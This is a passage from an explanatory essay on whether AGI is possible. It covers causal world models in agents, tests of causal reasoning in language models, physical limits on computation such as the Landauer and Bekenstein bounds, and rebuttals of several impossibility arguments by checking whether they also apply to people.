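One fix is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which requires knowing which parts of the record are its own actions and what caused the expert's. Another is to train the model on the results of its own choices. After enough guesses, its records will contain as many frogs as prizes, and it will no longer treat a guess as evidence. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) tested this with a padlock game. An expert who knew the 15-bit code always opened the lock on the first try, and a model that imitated the expert wrongly behaved as though its own guesses had worked. Further training on its own attempts reduced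 the error. Reinforcement learning should help in a similar way, because it also trains a model on the results of its own choices.

### Why robust agents need causal knowledge

The replies so far show that AI systems can get causal information. Two proofs from Google DeepMind show that some kinds of competence require it.

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps making good decisions when someone intervenes on that environment. Their proof reconstructs the model from the agent's decisions alone.

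To illustrate the method with the pumps, suppose an agent bets on whether Y is running. A correct bet pays £1 for "running" and £2 for "off". The engineer sets X by hand and announces the probability q that it will be on. If X starts Y, then Y runs with probability q, and the agent should switch from "off" to "running" when q rises above 2/3. If Y starts X, the engineer's action makes no difference to Y, and the agent should always bet on "off". An observer can work out the direction of the link from whether the agent switches, and its strength from the value of q at which the agent switches. If Y ran on only 80 percent of the days when X was on, and never when X was off, a good agent would switch when q reached 83 percent.

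The proof assumes that the agent does well under a very wide range of interventions, covering every variable that matters to the outcome, and that it knows which intervention has taken place. It also assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the environment, just as a bet doesn't affect the pumps, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without this condition. The proof excludes a few finely balanced environments. If the agent's decisions are good but not perfect, the reconstructed model is only approximate and may leave out weak links.

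This partly supports the critics. An agent trained only on the ordinary log of the two pumps can't learn which way the wire runs, so its training can't guarantee that it will bet well once the engineer starts to intervene. The proof shows that a limit on what data can reveal also limits how robust an agent can be. But it applies to any agent, regardless of design or training, so a language model that does well under enough interventions has causal knowledge, even though it learned by predicting text.

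The same limit applies to people who try to understand an AI by watching it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Alexis Bellot and colleagues ask how well an observer can infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour and use them to predict what it will do in a new environment. Suppose the observer has seen the agent bet only on days when nobody touched the pumps. An agent that thinks X starts Y and one that thinks Y starts X would have placed the same bets on those days, and would bet differently only when the engineer stepped in. Bellot and colleagues derive bounds on what the agent might do in the new environment, and behavioural data alone can't narrow them further.

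### World models in general agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Here a world model gives the probabilities of what happens next after each action in each situation. An agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned such a model, and an observer can extract it by giving the agent either-or choices.

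Suppose pulling a lever delivers a part 70 percent of the time. The observer asks the agent to pull it ten times and to choose one of two goals beforehand, getting at most k parts or getting more than k. With k = 6, "at most" has a 35 percent chance of success, so a good agent chooses "more than". With k = 7, "at most" has a 62 percent chance, so the agent switches to "at most". The observer can infer from this switch that the lever works about seven times in ten, although the agent never stated a probability.

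For a true probability p, the error of the extracted estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of steps in a goal the agent can handle. The failure rate δ is relative to the best possible agent, so an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90 percent as often as the best one. For the lever, such an agent's estimate would be within about 7 percentage points if n = 101, and within 0.7 points if n = 10,001. An agent that can handle goals with more steps must therefore have a more accurate model.

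The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, that the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other, and that it doesn't choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or that randomise, as long as δ is below one half. So an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising its decisions.

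Agents that optimize only for the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities, so it doesn't need a world model. They also point out that handling new goals takes less causal knowledge than handling new environments. An agent that knows what each action leads to can plan perfectly without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. It needs to know that only if someone might change the system.

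Richens and colleagues conclude that building a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world it acts in. Where nobody can learn such a model in advance, an agent will have to learn as it goes, no faster than it can interact with the world. They apply this conclusion to natural agents as well as artificial ones. The requirement is demanding, but people meet it well enough to count as intelligent.

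### Tests of causal reasoning in AI systems

Whether current systems meet the requirement is an empirical question. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that language models could correctly identify the cause in 97 percent of real-world pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature. A model could do this by reproducing from its training data the fact that altitude affects temperature. Richens and Everitt note that researchers disagree about whether such scores reflect real causal reasoning.

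Later tests used problems that a model can't have memorised. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), by Aniket Vashishtha and colleagues, turned the levels of the hierarchy into questions about short computer programs. For an intervention, a model has to predict a program's output after a change to its input. For a counterfactual, it sees an output that depended partly on a hidden value, and has to work out that value and use it to predict the output for a different input. This is the same reasoning as in the medical trial, where one works out U from X and Y before changing X. Strong models of the time, such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, were 25 to 40 percent less accurate on the counterfactual questions than on the intervention questions.

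The gap was partly due to training. Reinforcement learning on problems of this kind made smaller models 1.5 to 2 times as accurate on programs with a structure they hadn't been trained on, and it also improved their performance on mathematical word problems.

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), by Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues, tested language models on both experimenting and reasoning. It used a task from child psychology in which a machine switches on when certain objects are on top of it, and the player tries different objects to find out which ones matter. The models did well when any one of the special objects was enough to switch the machine on, but much worse when two were needed together, even with equally good evidence. Adults have the same bias, which the models may have picked up from human writing. The researchers reduced the bias by having the model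 list possible explanations and eliminate those that its results contradicted.

These scores are for models from 2025, so they don't show how well newer systems reason about causes. A harder test would give a system an open-ended research problem and let it choose its own experiments. If it picked informative interventions and interpreted the results correctly, that would be strong evidence against the claim that systems built on text prediction can't investigate causes.

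Success in one field wouldn't guarantee success in another, because some fields are much easier to experiment in. AI researchers can change a single setting and run the training again with everything else the same, including the random numbers if necessary, whereas a doctor can't return a patient to their earlier condition to try a different treatment.

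## Checking the limits on any physical system that predicts its world

Even an AI system that could run any experiment would still be a physical object inside the world it studies. Some limits follow from this alone, so a better algorithm can't remove them. One is logical and would hold in any universe, while others depend on constants of nature, such as the speed of light.

### A question the predictor must get wrong

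In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in nature and all the forces at work, and could analyse all these data. It would know the future as well as the past. In *Physical limits of inference*, David Wolpert (2007) proves that no intellect inside the universe could predict everything.

Suppose a computer answers questions about the future by showing "yes" or "no" on a screen at 11 a.m. A circuit connects the screen to a lamp, which will be on at noon if the screen shows "no" and off if it shows "yes". If someone asks the computer whether the lamp will be on at noon, either answer will be wrong, so extra computing power wouldn't help.

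The lamp resembles the sequence in Legg's theorem, in which each digit is the opposite of the prediction. But Legg's theorem applies only to predictors that are programs, while Wolpert's result would also apply to a machine that could solve the halting problem. This difficulty doesn't arise in the theory of AIXI, because the theory places the agent outside the world it models.

### Inference devices

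Wolpert noticed that observing, predicting, remembering and controlling have a common structure. Someone sets up a device to answer a question, and the device gives an answer. Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is then a pair of functions:

X(u) = the device's setup in history u, including the question it has to answer

Y(u) = the device's answer in history u, either "yes" or "no"

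Let Γ(u) be some fact about the history, such as whether the sky is clear or cloudy at noon. The device infers Γ if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "does Γ have this value?" For the sky, it needs one setup that always correctly answers "will it be clear?" and another that always correctly answers "will it be cloudy?"

The proof takes Γ to be the device's own answer, Y. To infer Y, the device would need a setup in which it always correctly answers the question "is your answer 'no'?" Either answer would be wrong, so there is no such setup. Every device therefore has at least one fact it can't infer. Logicians call this kind of proof a diagonal argument.

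The argument also works without the lamp. In a deterministic universe, each possible state at 11 a.m. in which the screen shows "yes" leads to a particular state at noon. The computer can't reliably say whether the actual noon state will be outside this set of noon states.

The proof assumes almost nothing about physics. It holds even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum uncertainty, and even for devices that send signals faster than light. Adding a second computer to answer the questions the first gets wrong doesn't avoid the limit. Wolpert (2017) points out in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that the two computers together form a single device, which has its own question that it can't answer correctly.

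The theorem rules out an infallible predictor of everything, but it doesn't put any particular fact out of reach of AI. A bystander who sees the screen at 11 a.m. can predict the lamp. Wolpert proves that for any given fact, some possible device infers it, although his definition of inference counts answers that are right by accident.

### Two devices that predict each other

Wolpert also proves that two devices can't infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Suppose Bob has to say whether Alice will answer "yes", while Alice has to say whether Bob will answer "no". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right.

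If the two systems only have to be right most of the time, Wolpert shows that both can come as close as we like to perfect accuracy, provided that this clashing pair of questions rarely comes up. But if an independent toss of a fair coin chooses between two setups for each system, they can't both average more than 75 percent accuracy over their two questions. They can both reach 75 percent by always getting one question right and doing no better than chance on the other.

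### Forecasts that change the outcome

Most useful questions are not like the one about the lamp. A forecast of rain has practically no effect on the rain. Even when a forecast does change the outcome, the forecaster can often allow for this. Suppose a road will have a 30-minute delay if nobody hears about it. Each minute of delay that a traffic app announces leads some drivers to take another route, which cuts the real delay by half a minute. If the app announces 30 minutes, the delay will be 15. If it announces 20, the delay will be 30 − 10 = 20 minutes, so the forecast is correct.

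The lamp has no such self-consistent answer. Wolpert says that well-established methods in control engineering refute some earlier writers' claim that a prediction can never account for its own effects. Success on every question still can't be guaranteed, but an AGI wouldn't need that guarantee, because people don't have it either.

### Ceilings on speed and memory

The laws of physics add limits with definite numbers:

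| Limit | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer: least energy to erase one bit | kT ln 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature |
| Bremermann: fastest processing by a mass m | mc²/h | 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for 1 kg |
| Margolus–Levitin: most changes of state per second with energy E | 4E/h | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ for 1 kg |
| Bekenstein: most bits in a sphere of radius R with energy E | 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) | 2.6 × 10⁴² for 1 kg within 10 cm |

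Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature, c is the speed of light, h is Planck's constant and ħ is h/2π. The figures for 1 kg are based on all the energy in its mass, E = mc².

Hans-Joachim Bremermann derived his limit in 1962 from the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), reports that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting that principle. Margolus and Levitin derived a sounder limit in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proving that a quantum system with average energy E needs at least h/4E seconds to reach a state that a measurement could fully distinguish from the original. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total rate of computation, because each processor then runs more slowly.

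Lloyd used this result to describe an "ultimate laptop" that weighs 1 kg and occupies one litre. Ordinary laptops are much slower because nearly all of their energy is in the form of mass, which does no computing, and because they use billions of electrons to store each bit. To reach the limit, a laptop would have to compute with about as much energy as a 21-megaton nuclear explosion releases.

Even this limit isn't completely firm. Stephen Jordan argued in 2017 that energy alone doesn't limit the speed of computation, because a quantum computer can take useful steps without each new state being fully distinguishable from the previous one. On this view, a firm limit would also need assumptions about how densely a machine can store information and how fast signals travel.

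The limit on memory is just as remote. Bekenstein (2008), in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, defends it for any complete system whose own gravity is weak. The ceiling for a 1 kg sphere is about 10²⁹ times the 1.6 × 10¹³ bits taken up by a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters. Physicists still discuss exactly what the bound limits. According to *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023), the widely accepted proven version, by Horacio Casini, is about how well measurements can tell states apart, and it doesn't fully capture Bekenstein's original idea. The answer makes no practical difference to AI because the ceiling is so high.

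### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Landauer's limit is more relevant to ordinary engineering, because data centres pay for their electricity. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release heat. Before erasure, the memory could hold 0 or 1, and afterwards it holds 0 either way. The laws of motion never merge two different states of the whole world into one, so the difference must survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of molecules. *On Landauer's principle and bound for infinite systems* (2017) notes that experiments have confirmed the principle's predictions.

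A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. At 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If the computing equipment in a very large AI data centre uses 946 megawatts, it can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁹ bits per second, 47 million times the brain's limit.

Although these figures don't measure intelligence, they show that Landauer's limit can't rule out human-level AI. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so that is enough power to erase however many bits a physical system must erase to think as well as a person.

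Today's machines are far from the limit. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses up to 700 watts to do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Even if every operation had to erase 1,000 bits, the chip would use 240,000 times the minimum energy.

### How reversible computing avoids the cost

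John von Neumann suggested in the 1950s that every logical step must release at least this much heat. Landauer showed that only steps that lose information must do so. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input is always recoverable from its output. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate loses information.

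A Toffoli gate can compute AND without losing information. It leaves both inputs unchanged and flips a third bit only if both inputs are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the two inputs. Applying the gate again returns it to 0.

In 1973, the physicist Charles Bennett showed that steps of this kind are enough for any computation. The machine works out the answer, copies it into blank memory and then runs the calculation backwards to undo its intermediate results rather than erase them. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, adds that this needn't take much more time or memory if the machine keeps a copy of its input. In some designs, the energy used per step can be as close to zero as we like if the machine runs slowly enough.

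Reversible computing therefore avoids Landauer's limit in principle. A real machine would still lose energy through friction or electrical resistance, and would have to erase some bits when it corrected errors. Almost all existing computers erase information constantly and use far more energy than the limit requires, so engineers can make them much more efficient before it becomes an obstacle.

### Perrier's energy bounds for intelligence

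Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to turn Landauer's limit into a limit on intelligence. Perrier scores intelligence as a weighted total of performance on a set of tasks, and assumes that the score I can't exceed α times the number of bits erased. The constant α is the most intelligence that one erasure can yield. A system that earns the score over τ seconds then needs an average power of at least

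P ≥ I × kT ln 2/(ατ)

The result depends almost entirely on α, which nobody has measured and Perrier's formula doesn't determine. Suppose a system must score 100 points on a one-second test. If each point takes at least 10¹² erasures, the minimum power is about 0.3 millionths of a watt. If each point takes at least 10²¹ erasures, the minimum is about 290 watts, more than 14 human brains use.

The assumption is also doubtful. Perrier argues that planning requires irreversible steps because an agent has to merge possible histories and overwrite old memories. But Bennett's method can make any deterministic computation reversible, including planning. A reversible planning program would solve the same tasks with far fewer erasures, so the same α would no longer limit its score. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how generally the proposed link between intelligence and irreversible computation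 holds.

*Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026) extends the theory to reusable structures, such as trained weights. In a model where solving a task means searching for the right program, a structure that contains b bits about a class of tasks can speed up solving them by a factor of at most about 2ᵇ. Similarly, the 10-bit note about the safe's switches cut the burglar's search by a factor of 1,024.

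Storing this information also takes a minimum amount of energy, so training saves energy overall only if people use the model enough. Under Landauer's limit alone, writing 16 trillion bits into a trillion-parameter model would take at least 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ joules, about what a brain uses in two billionths of a second. Real training uses vastly more energy because finding good weights takes computation and the hardware is inefficient. Perrier's bounds can be used to study energy efficiency, but they don't show that there is too little energy for AGI.

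### Chaos and the price of another digit

Some predictions fail because nobody can measure the present precisely enough. In a chaotic system, small errors grow roughly exponentially until the forecast is useless. If an error doubles every d days, then

length of forecast = d × log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ initial error)

Suppose a simple weather model starts with a temperature error of 0.1°C, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 6.4°C. The error can double six times before then, so the forecast lasts 12 days. Reducing the initial error to 0.01°C extends it to 18.6 days, and reducing it to 0.001°C extends it to 25.3 days. Each tenfold reduction in the initial error adds only about 6.6 days.

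The same calculation can be done in bits. A digit carries log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and the growing error uses up half a bit of precision per day. To forecast a year ahead, the model would need about 53 more digits of precision than it started with. No thermometer could provide them, and a faster computer can't replace them.

The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this could limit detailed forecasts to two or three weeks, however small the initial errors were.

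Some features of a chaotic system remain predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Chaos also limits a controller less than a forecaster if the controller can keep measuring and correcting. By the data-rate theorem, a controller needs only slightly more than half a bit of information per day to contain an error that doubles every two days. The main obstacle to controlling the weather is that nobody has a way to push it hard enough.

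### What a list of limits can settle

Genewein and colleagues collected the main limits that would apply even to a superintelligence:

| Kind of limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of signals and computation, the energy cost of erasing bits, and the information that fits in a given space |
| Real time | Learning about processes that nobody can simulate precisely enough, such as weather, living things and economies |
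| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter are possible, and how quickly and cheaply anyone can make them |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Prediction and control based on incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements |
| Complexity theory | Solving problems that need too much time or memory |
| Logic | Answering questions that no program or proof can settle |

Chaitin's theorem belongs with the limits of logic. Limits from complexity theory often apply only to a problem's hardest cases, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate methods can do well on the cases that come up in practice.

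They also warn that the list doesn't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could do a specific thing, such as cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. To argue from a physical limit that it couldn't, someone would have to know how much computation, energy or measurement the task requires.

We don't yet know how much detail a brain simulation needs, so we can't tell from physical limits alone whether a given data centre could run one. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating the signals between neurons in real time would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second, while simulating the random behaviour of individual molecules would take about 10⁴³. With ordinary irreversible computing, Landauer's limit would allow a 946-megawatt data centre to run the first simulation even if every operation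 erased a billion bits, but would rule out the second even if every operation erased only one.

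## Applying the same argument to people and ordinary computers

The speed-of-light limit and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit apply to brains as well as data centres, and people share many of the other limits that writers cite against AGI. To find out whether an argument against AGI would also count against things that already exist, one can replace "AI" in it with "a person", "a company" or "a spreadsheet" and check whether each step still works.

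If the argument also applies to people, it can't show that machines fall short of human intelligence, because people have human intelligence despite the limit. For example, neither claims software nor a clerk could see every possible version of the insurer's 30-question form, yet clerks settle claims competently. The argument may still show that every intelligence has limits.

If a step in the argument fails for a person, that step is the one to examine. For example, someone might argue that a program can't learn what annoys customers because it has no contact with them. The insurer's staff do talk to customers, so the difference is real, but the insurer could remove it by letting the program read their complaints.

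A spreadsheet that computes an accurate household budget is a counterexample to the claim that a machine that only manipulates symbols can't give correct answers about the real world.

Two systems can also have the same kind of limit but reach it at different points. A person and a crane can each lift only so much weight, for example, but the crane can lift more. Someone who accepts that a limit applies to both people and machines can therefore still argue that it affects machines more, but they need figures for both.

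### Schlereth's argument from Kolmogorov complexity

Schlereth (2025) argues in a series of papers that AGI is mathematically impossible because of an obstacle he calls the Infinite Choice Barrier. Writing as ICBTheory, in *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)* (2025), he summarised the version based on Kolmogorov complexity for the online forum Hacker News. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Many problems that people care about, especially those involving social meaning and shifting contexts, are incompressible. The shortest description of such a problem is the problem itself.
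2. A learner can't generalise from what it can't compress.
3. No finite algorithm can therefore learn these problems.
4. An AGI would be a finite algorithm that has to handle them, so AGI is impossible.

Whether "incompressible" implies "unlearnable" depends on what "learn" means. Suppose a hotel gives each of its 1,000 rooms a random six-digit door code. The list contains about 20,000 bits, and almost certainly no program much shorter than that can print it. But a lookup table can store the list in about 2.5 kilobytes and return the right code for every room. A finite algorithm can therefore learn an incompressible list by memorising it. Neither the algorithm nor a person can predict the code for a new room.

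Data can also be hard to compress and still contain a useful pattern. No code can shrink a long record of the 90/10 coin to much less than half its length, but an observer who always predicts heads is right nine times out of ten. Many real problems mix patterns and noise in this way.

The first premise is doubtful too. By Chaitin's theorem, no ordinary formal system can prove that a particular long record is incompressible, so Schlereth can't establish this mathematically for the records of any real social problem. Experience suggests that such records can be compressed. News articles are full of social meaning, and Greene compressed them heavily using a language model's predictions.

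### The other versions of the proof

*The Infinite Choice Barrier*, a summary of Schlereth's main proof, relies on Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Schlereth applies the theorem to the property of giving nearly optimal answers to every problem, and concludes that no program can have this property.

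That doesn't follow, because Rice's theorem limits how well we can check programs, not what they can do. For example, no program can always detect whether another program outputs 0 for every input, but it is easy to write a program that outputs 0 for every input.

The conclusion could still be true for a different reason, because no program can solve all the problems if they include every case of the halting function. But Schlereth's theorem compares machines with perfect answers, even though he defines AGI as an algorithmic system that performs all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. There is no evidence that people can solve every case either.

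In another version of the argument, Schlereth claims that entropy becomes infinite or undefined when extreme outcomes are common enough, which would make learning impossible. In his summary, he gives the condition as p(x) ~ x^(−α) with α ≤ 1, but such probabilities would add up to infinity instead of 1. He probably means that the chance of a result above x falls no faster than 1/x, which does make the average infinite.

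A game can have an infinite average payment but finite entropy. Suppose it pays £n with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), so it pays £1 half of the time, £2 a sixth of the time and £3 a twelfth of the time. The chance of winning at least £n is 1/n, so the average payment is infinite, but the entropy is only about 2.95 bits. Anyone who watches enough games can learn that half of them pay £1, but neither a person nor a computer can reliably estimate the average from past payments.

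Schlereth also argues that a system with a finite set of symbols can't invent new concepts, so an AI that knew only Newton's physics could never arrive at the idea that time is relative. But a finite alphabet can express an unlimited number of ideas, and Einstein explained relative time in ordinary German and existing mathematical notation. Similarly, a computer with a fixed set of instructions can write and run new programs.

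In 2026, Schlereth published a formalization that the proof checker Coq has verified, so its conclusions follow from its formal assumptions. Coq can't check whether those assumptions describe real AI systems, or whether they also apply to people.

### "How is your brain doing it then?"

That was the first reply to the Kolmogorov post, according to frontpage, which copies Hacker News discussions. Other readers developed the objection, arguing that the brain is a physical system and physics seems to be computable, so a computer could in principle simulate a brain and do what it does.

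Schlereth replied that simulating a system is different from being that system, since simulated water isn't wet and a simulated fridge won't cool a beer. This is a serious point about consciousness, which might depend on what a system is made of, but AGI is defined by what a system can do. A simulated calculator gives real sums, and a simulated mathematician who proved a theorem would produce a real proof.

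He also replied that people are finite but not "symbol-bound". They act before they fully understand a problem, and may redefine it partway through. Machines, in his view, need everything defined first. But a chess program with ten seconds left plays the best move it has found, without having analysed the whole game.

In *The Infinite Choice Barrier*, Schlereth writes that humans decide non-computable problems "and may still be wrong." This applies a lower standard to people than to machines. If wrong answers are allowed, a program that always answers "yes" also decides every case of the halting problem. If people are allowed mistakes, machines must be too, and the impossibility result no longer holds.

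Incompressibility could separate people from computers only if people had some power that no program has. For example, the digits of Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops, are incompressible, but a mind that could solve the halting problem could work them out. We can't use Kolmogorov complexity to determine whether human minds have any such power, so Schlereth needs a separate argument that they do.

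### Measured limits on people

Psychologists have measured some human limits in bits. In 1952, William Hick found that people take longer to respond to a signal when there are more signals it could have been. Ray Hyman showed a year later that the average reaction time depends on entropy:

reaction time = a + bH

Typical values are 0.2 seconds for a and 0.15 seconds per bit for b. Suppose someone must press the button under whichever light comes on. With these values, they take 0.35 seconds on average if there are two equally likely lights and 0.65 seconds if there are eight. If one of the eight comes on 90 percent of the time and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.75 bits and the average falls to 0.31 seconds. The effect shrinks with practice and nearly disappears when the signal is a vibration under the finger that has to respond.

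Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated the information rate of human behaviour in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters per second. English carries roughly 1 bit per character, because much of it is predictable, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for other skills. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A champion who solves the cube blindfolded may study it for 5.5 seconds, taking in about 12 bits per second.

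The senses take in about a billion bits per second, so only about one bit in 100 million reaches deliberate behaviour such as typing. Critics object that the estimate leaves out the constant fine control of muscles. Even so, the rate is surprisingly low for deliberate tasks. By the same count, a language model that writes 400 characters per second produces 400 bits per second. The higher rate doesn't make the model more intelligent than the typist, but the comparison shows that a low rate of information processing can't rule out general intelligence.

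Dresp-Langley (2021), in *On Information Processing Limitations In Humans and Machines*, accepts that people and machines both have limits but argues that in people, unconscious processes running in parallel throughout the brain make up for the limited capacity of conscious thought. When uncertainty is critically high, a human expert can therefore fall back on intuition, which Dresp-Langley says a machine can't do.

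If true, this would mean the argument applies differently to people and computers, but the lecture reports no experiment that compares the two. An expert's intuition is largely quick judgement based on long experience. AlphaZero's network does something similar when it suggests promising moves before any search begins. Intuition also cannot supply missing information. A doctor's hunch may draw on thousands of earlier patients, but nobody can predict fair coin tosses by intuition.

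### Bishop's case that computers can't understand

A more direct way to exempt people from the argument is to deny that human thought is computation. Bishop (2020) gives three arguments for this view in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*.

The first is John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagines sitting in a room and using a rule book to choose which Chinese symbols to send out in response to the ones that come in. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand Chinese. A computer also just follows rules for symbols, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

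A common reply is that the whole system understands Chinese even though Searle, who is only one part of it, doesn't. But even if Searle is right, his argument doesn't limit AGI, because he assumes that the room answers as well as a person. A machine that could do this would have the conversational abilities AGI requires, whether or not it understood anything.

The second argument comes from the physicist Roger Penrose, who based it on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose a procedure A contains every method that mathematicians know to be reliable for showing that a computation never stops, and A stops only when it has shown this. Consider a computation that consists of running A on that same computation. If the computation stopped, A would have shown that it never stops, which is a contradiction. So it never stops. A mathematician can follow this reasoning, but A can never produce the same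 result, so A doesn't contain every method that mathematicians know to be reliable.

The mathematician can be sure of the result only if they are sure that A never makes a mistake. Penrose therefore concludes that mathematicians don't use a procedure they could know to be sound. They might still use one they can't know to be sound. Nobody can prove that a large language model always reasons soundly either, so this conclusion is compatible with AGI.

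People also fail a version of the same test. In 1962, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered John Lucas, who had made an earlier form of the argument, with a sentence much like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert. Bishop acknowledges that critics have attacked the Gödel argument since it appeared, but notes that logicians don't all agree on where it goes wrong.

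The third argument, Bishop's own, is about consciousness. Over a fixed period with known inputs, a program goes through one particular series of states. A simple counter also goes through a series of states, and we can pair its first state with the program's first, its second with the program's second, and so on. We can do the same with the changing states of a rock. Bishop argues that if going through the right states were enough to make a computer conscious, rocks would be conscious too, which is absurd.

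Critics reply that the rock matches only one run of the program and wouldn't respond correctly if the inputs changed. Bishop has answered this objection in other papers. Whoever is right, an unconscious machine could still be an AGI unless some human task requires consciousness.

Bishop thinks that understanding matters for ability, because a machine without it can't easily transfer knowledge from one field to another. His evidence includes an image classifier that classified a specially altered toy turtle as a rifle from every angle tested, and Apple's assistant Siri, which didn't detect anything odd about a "litre of books". These examples illustrate the weaknesses of those systems well, but optical illusions fool people too, and a few failures can't show what every possible program will get wrong.

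### Brains as systems that nobody can model

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) argues that AGI is impossible because human intelligence belongs to a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and no mathematical model of such a system can run on a computer. This argument doesn't apply to people in the same way, because a person has a brain and doesn't need a model of one.

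*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) sets out the argument and its weaknesses. Landgrebe and Smith point out that a complex system's behaviour can depend on much more than its last few states, and that averages over time lose important information about it. Language is their main example. People change how they use words as they talk, so no fixed collection of past conversations is a fair sample of future ones. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that statistical learning can't master language, and that no other known kind of model can either.

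Rapaport replies that the lack of a known model doesn't show that no model is possible. To prove impossibility, Landgrebe and Smith would have to rule out methods that nobody has invented yet. He adds that experts they cite on complex systems actually describe such systems as algorithmic.

He also questions whether AGI needs an accurate model of the brain. An emulation reproduces how a system works in detail, while a simulation, in his terms, only has to produce the same results. Many AI researchers aim for simulation. A weather model, for example, can generate a realistic July without forecasting any particular day. Similarly, an AI can say something sensible without predicting what a particular person would say next.

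The substitution test also applies to the standard of success. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't have it, and Rapaport suggests comparing how many serious accidents human drivers and self-driving cars have instead. People also hold conversations without being able to predict each other exactly.

### Uses that no list contains

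In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that organisms in general, not just people, notice and exploit opportunities that no one could have listed in advance. Kauffman often uses the example of a screwdriver, which can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. No rule generates all its uses, because they depend on what else is around and what someone wants to do. They argue that an algorithm, by contrast, can't find truly new possibilities because it works within those its designer has defined.

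But nobody has a full list of a screwdriver's uses, and people manage without one. They think of a possible use when they need it and try it. In principle, a program could list every English sentence of up to 100 words, and many would describe new uses. The hard part is working out which uses are practical, and a robot can test a screwdriver under a door just as a person can.

Roli and colleagues' deeper reason for treating organisms differently is that an organism has to keep itself alive, which gives it goals of its own and makes some things matter to it. A machine gets its goals from someone else, so it may have no reason to notice an opportunity that nobody asked it to look for. This difference could matter if AGI had to choose its own purposes. But under the usual definition, AGI only has to do the tasks that people can do, and the goal "keep this door open" is enough to make the screwdriver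 useful.

### What evolution supplied

The inductive bias that people inherit from evolution may explain why children learn so quickly. A child hears fewer than about 100 million words by age 13, while the language model in Hoffmann's example was trained on roughly 10,000 times as much text. On this view, AI would have to repeat much of what evolution did before it could learn as people do.

Unlike the arguments about understanding and life, this one uses information theory, and we can check the amounts. LeCun estimates that a full description of the brain's connections takes about 500,000 times as many bits as the genome's 6.2 billion. The genome therefore can't contain a separate instruction for each connection. It has to supply much shorter rules for growing a brain, which then learns from experience.

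A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up about 2,600 times as many bits as the genome, so it has room for an equally large bias. But the ceiling doesn't measure how hard it is to find the right bits. The genome came from selection among an enormous number of organisms, and developers may need a great deal of computation to find equally good parameters.

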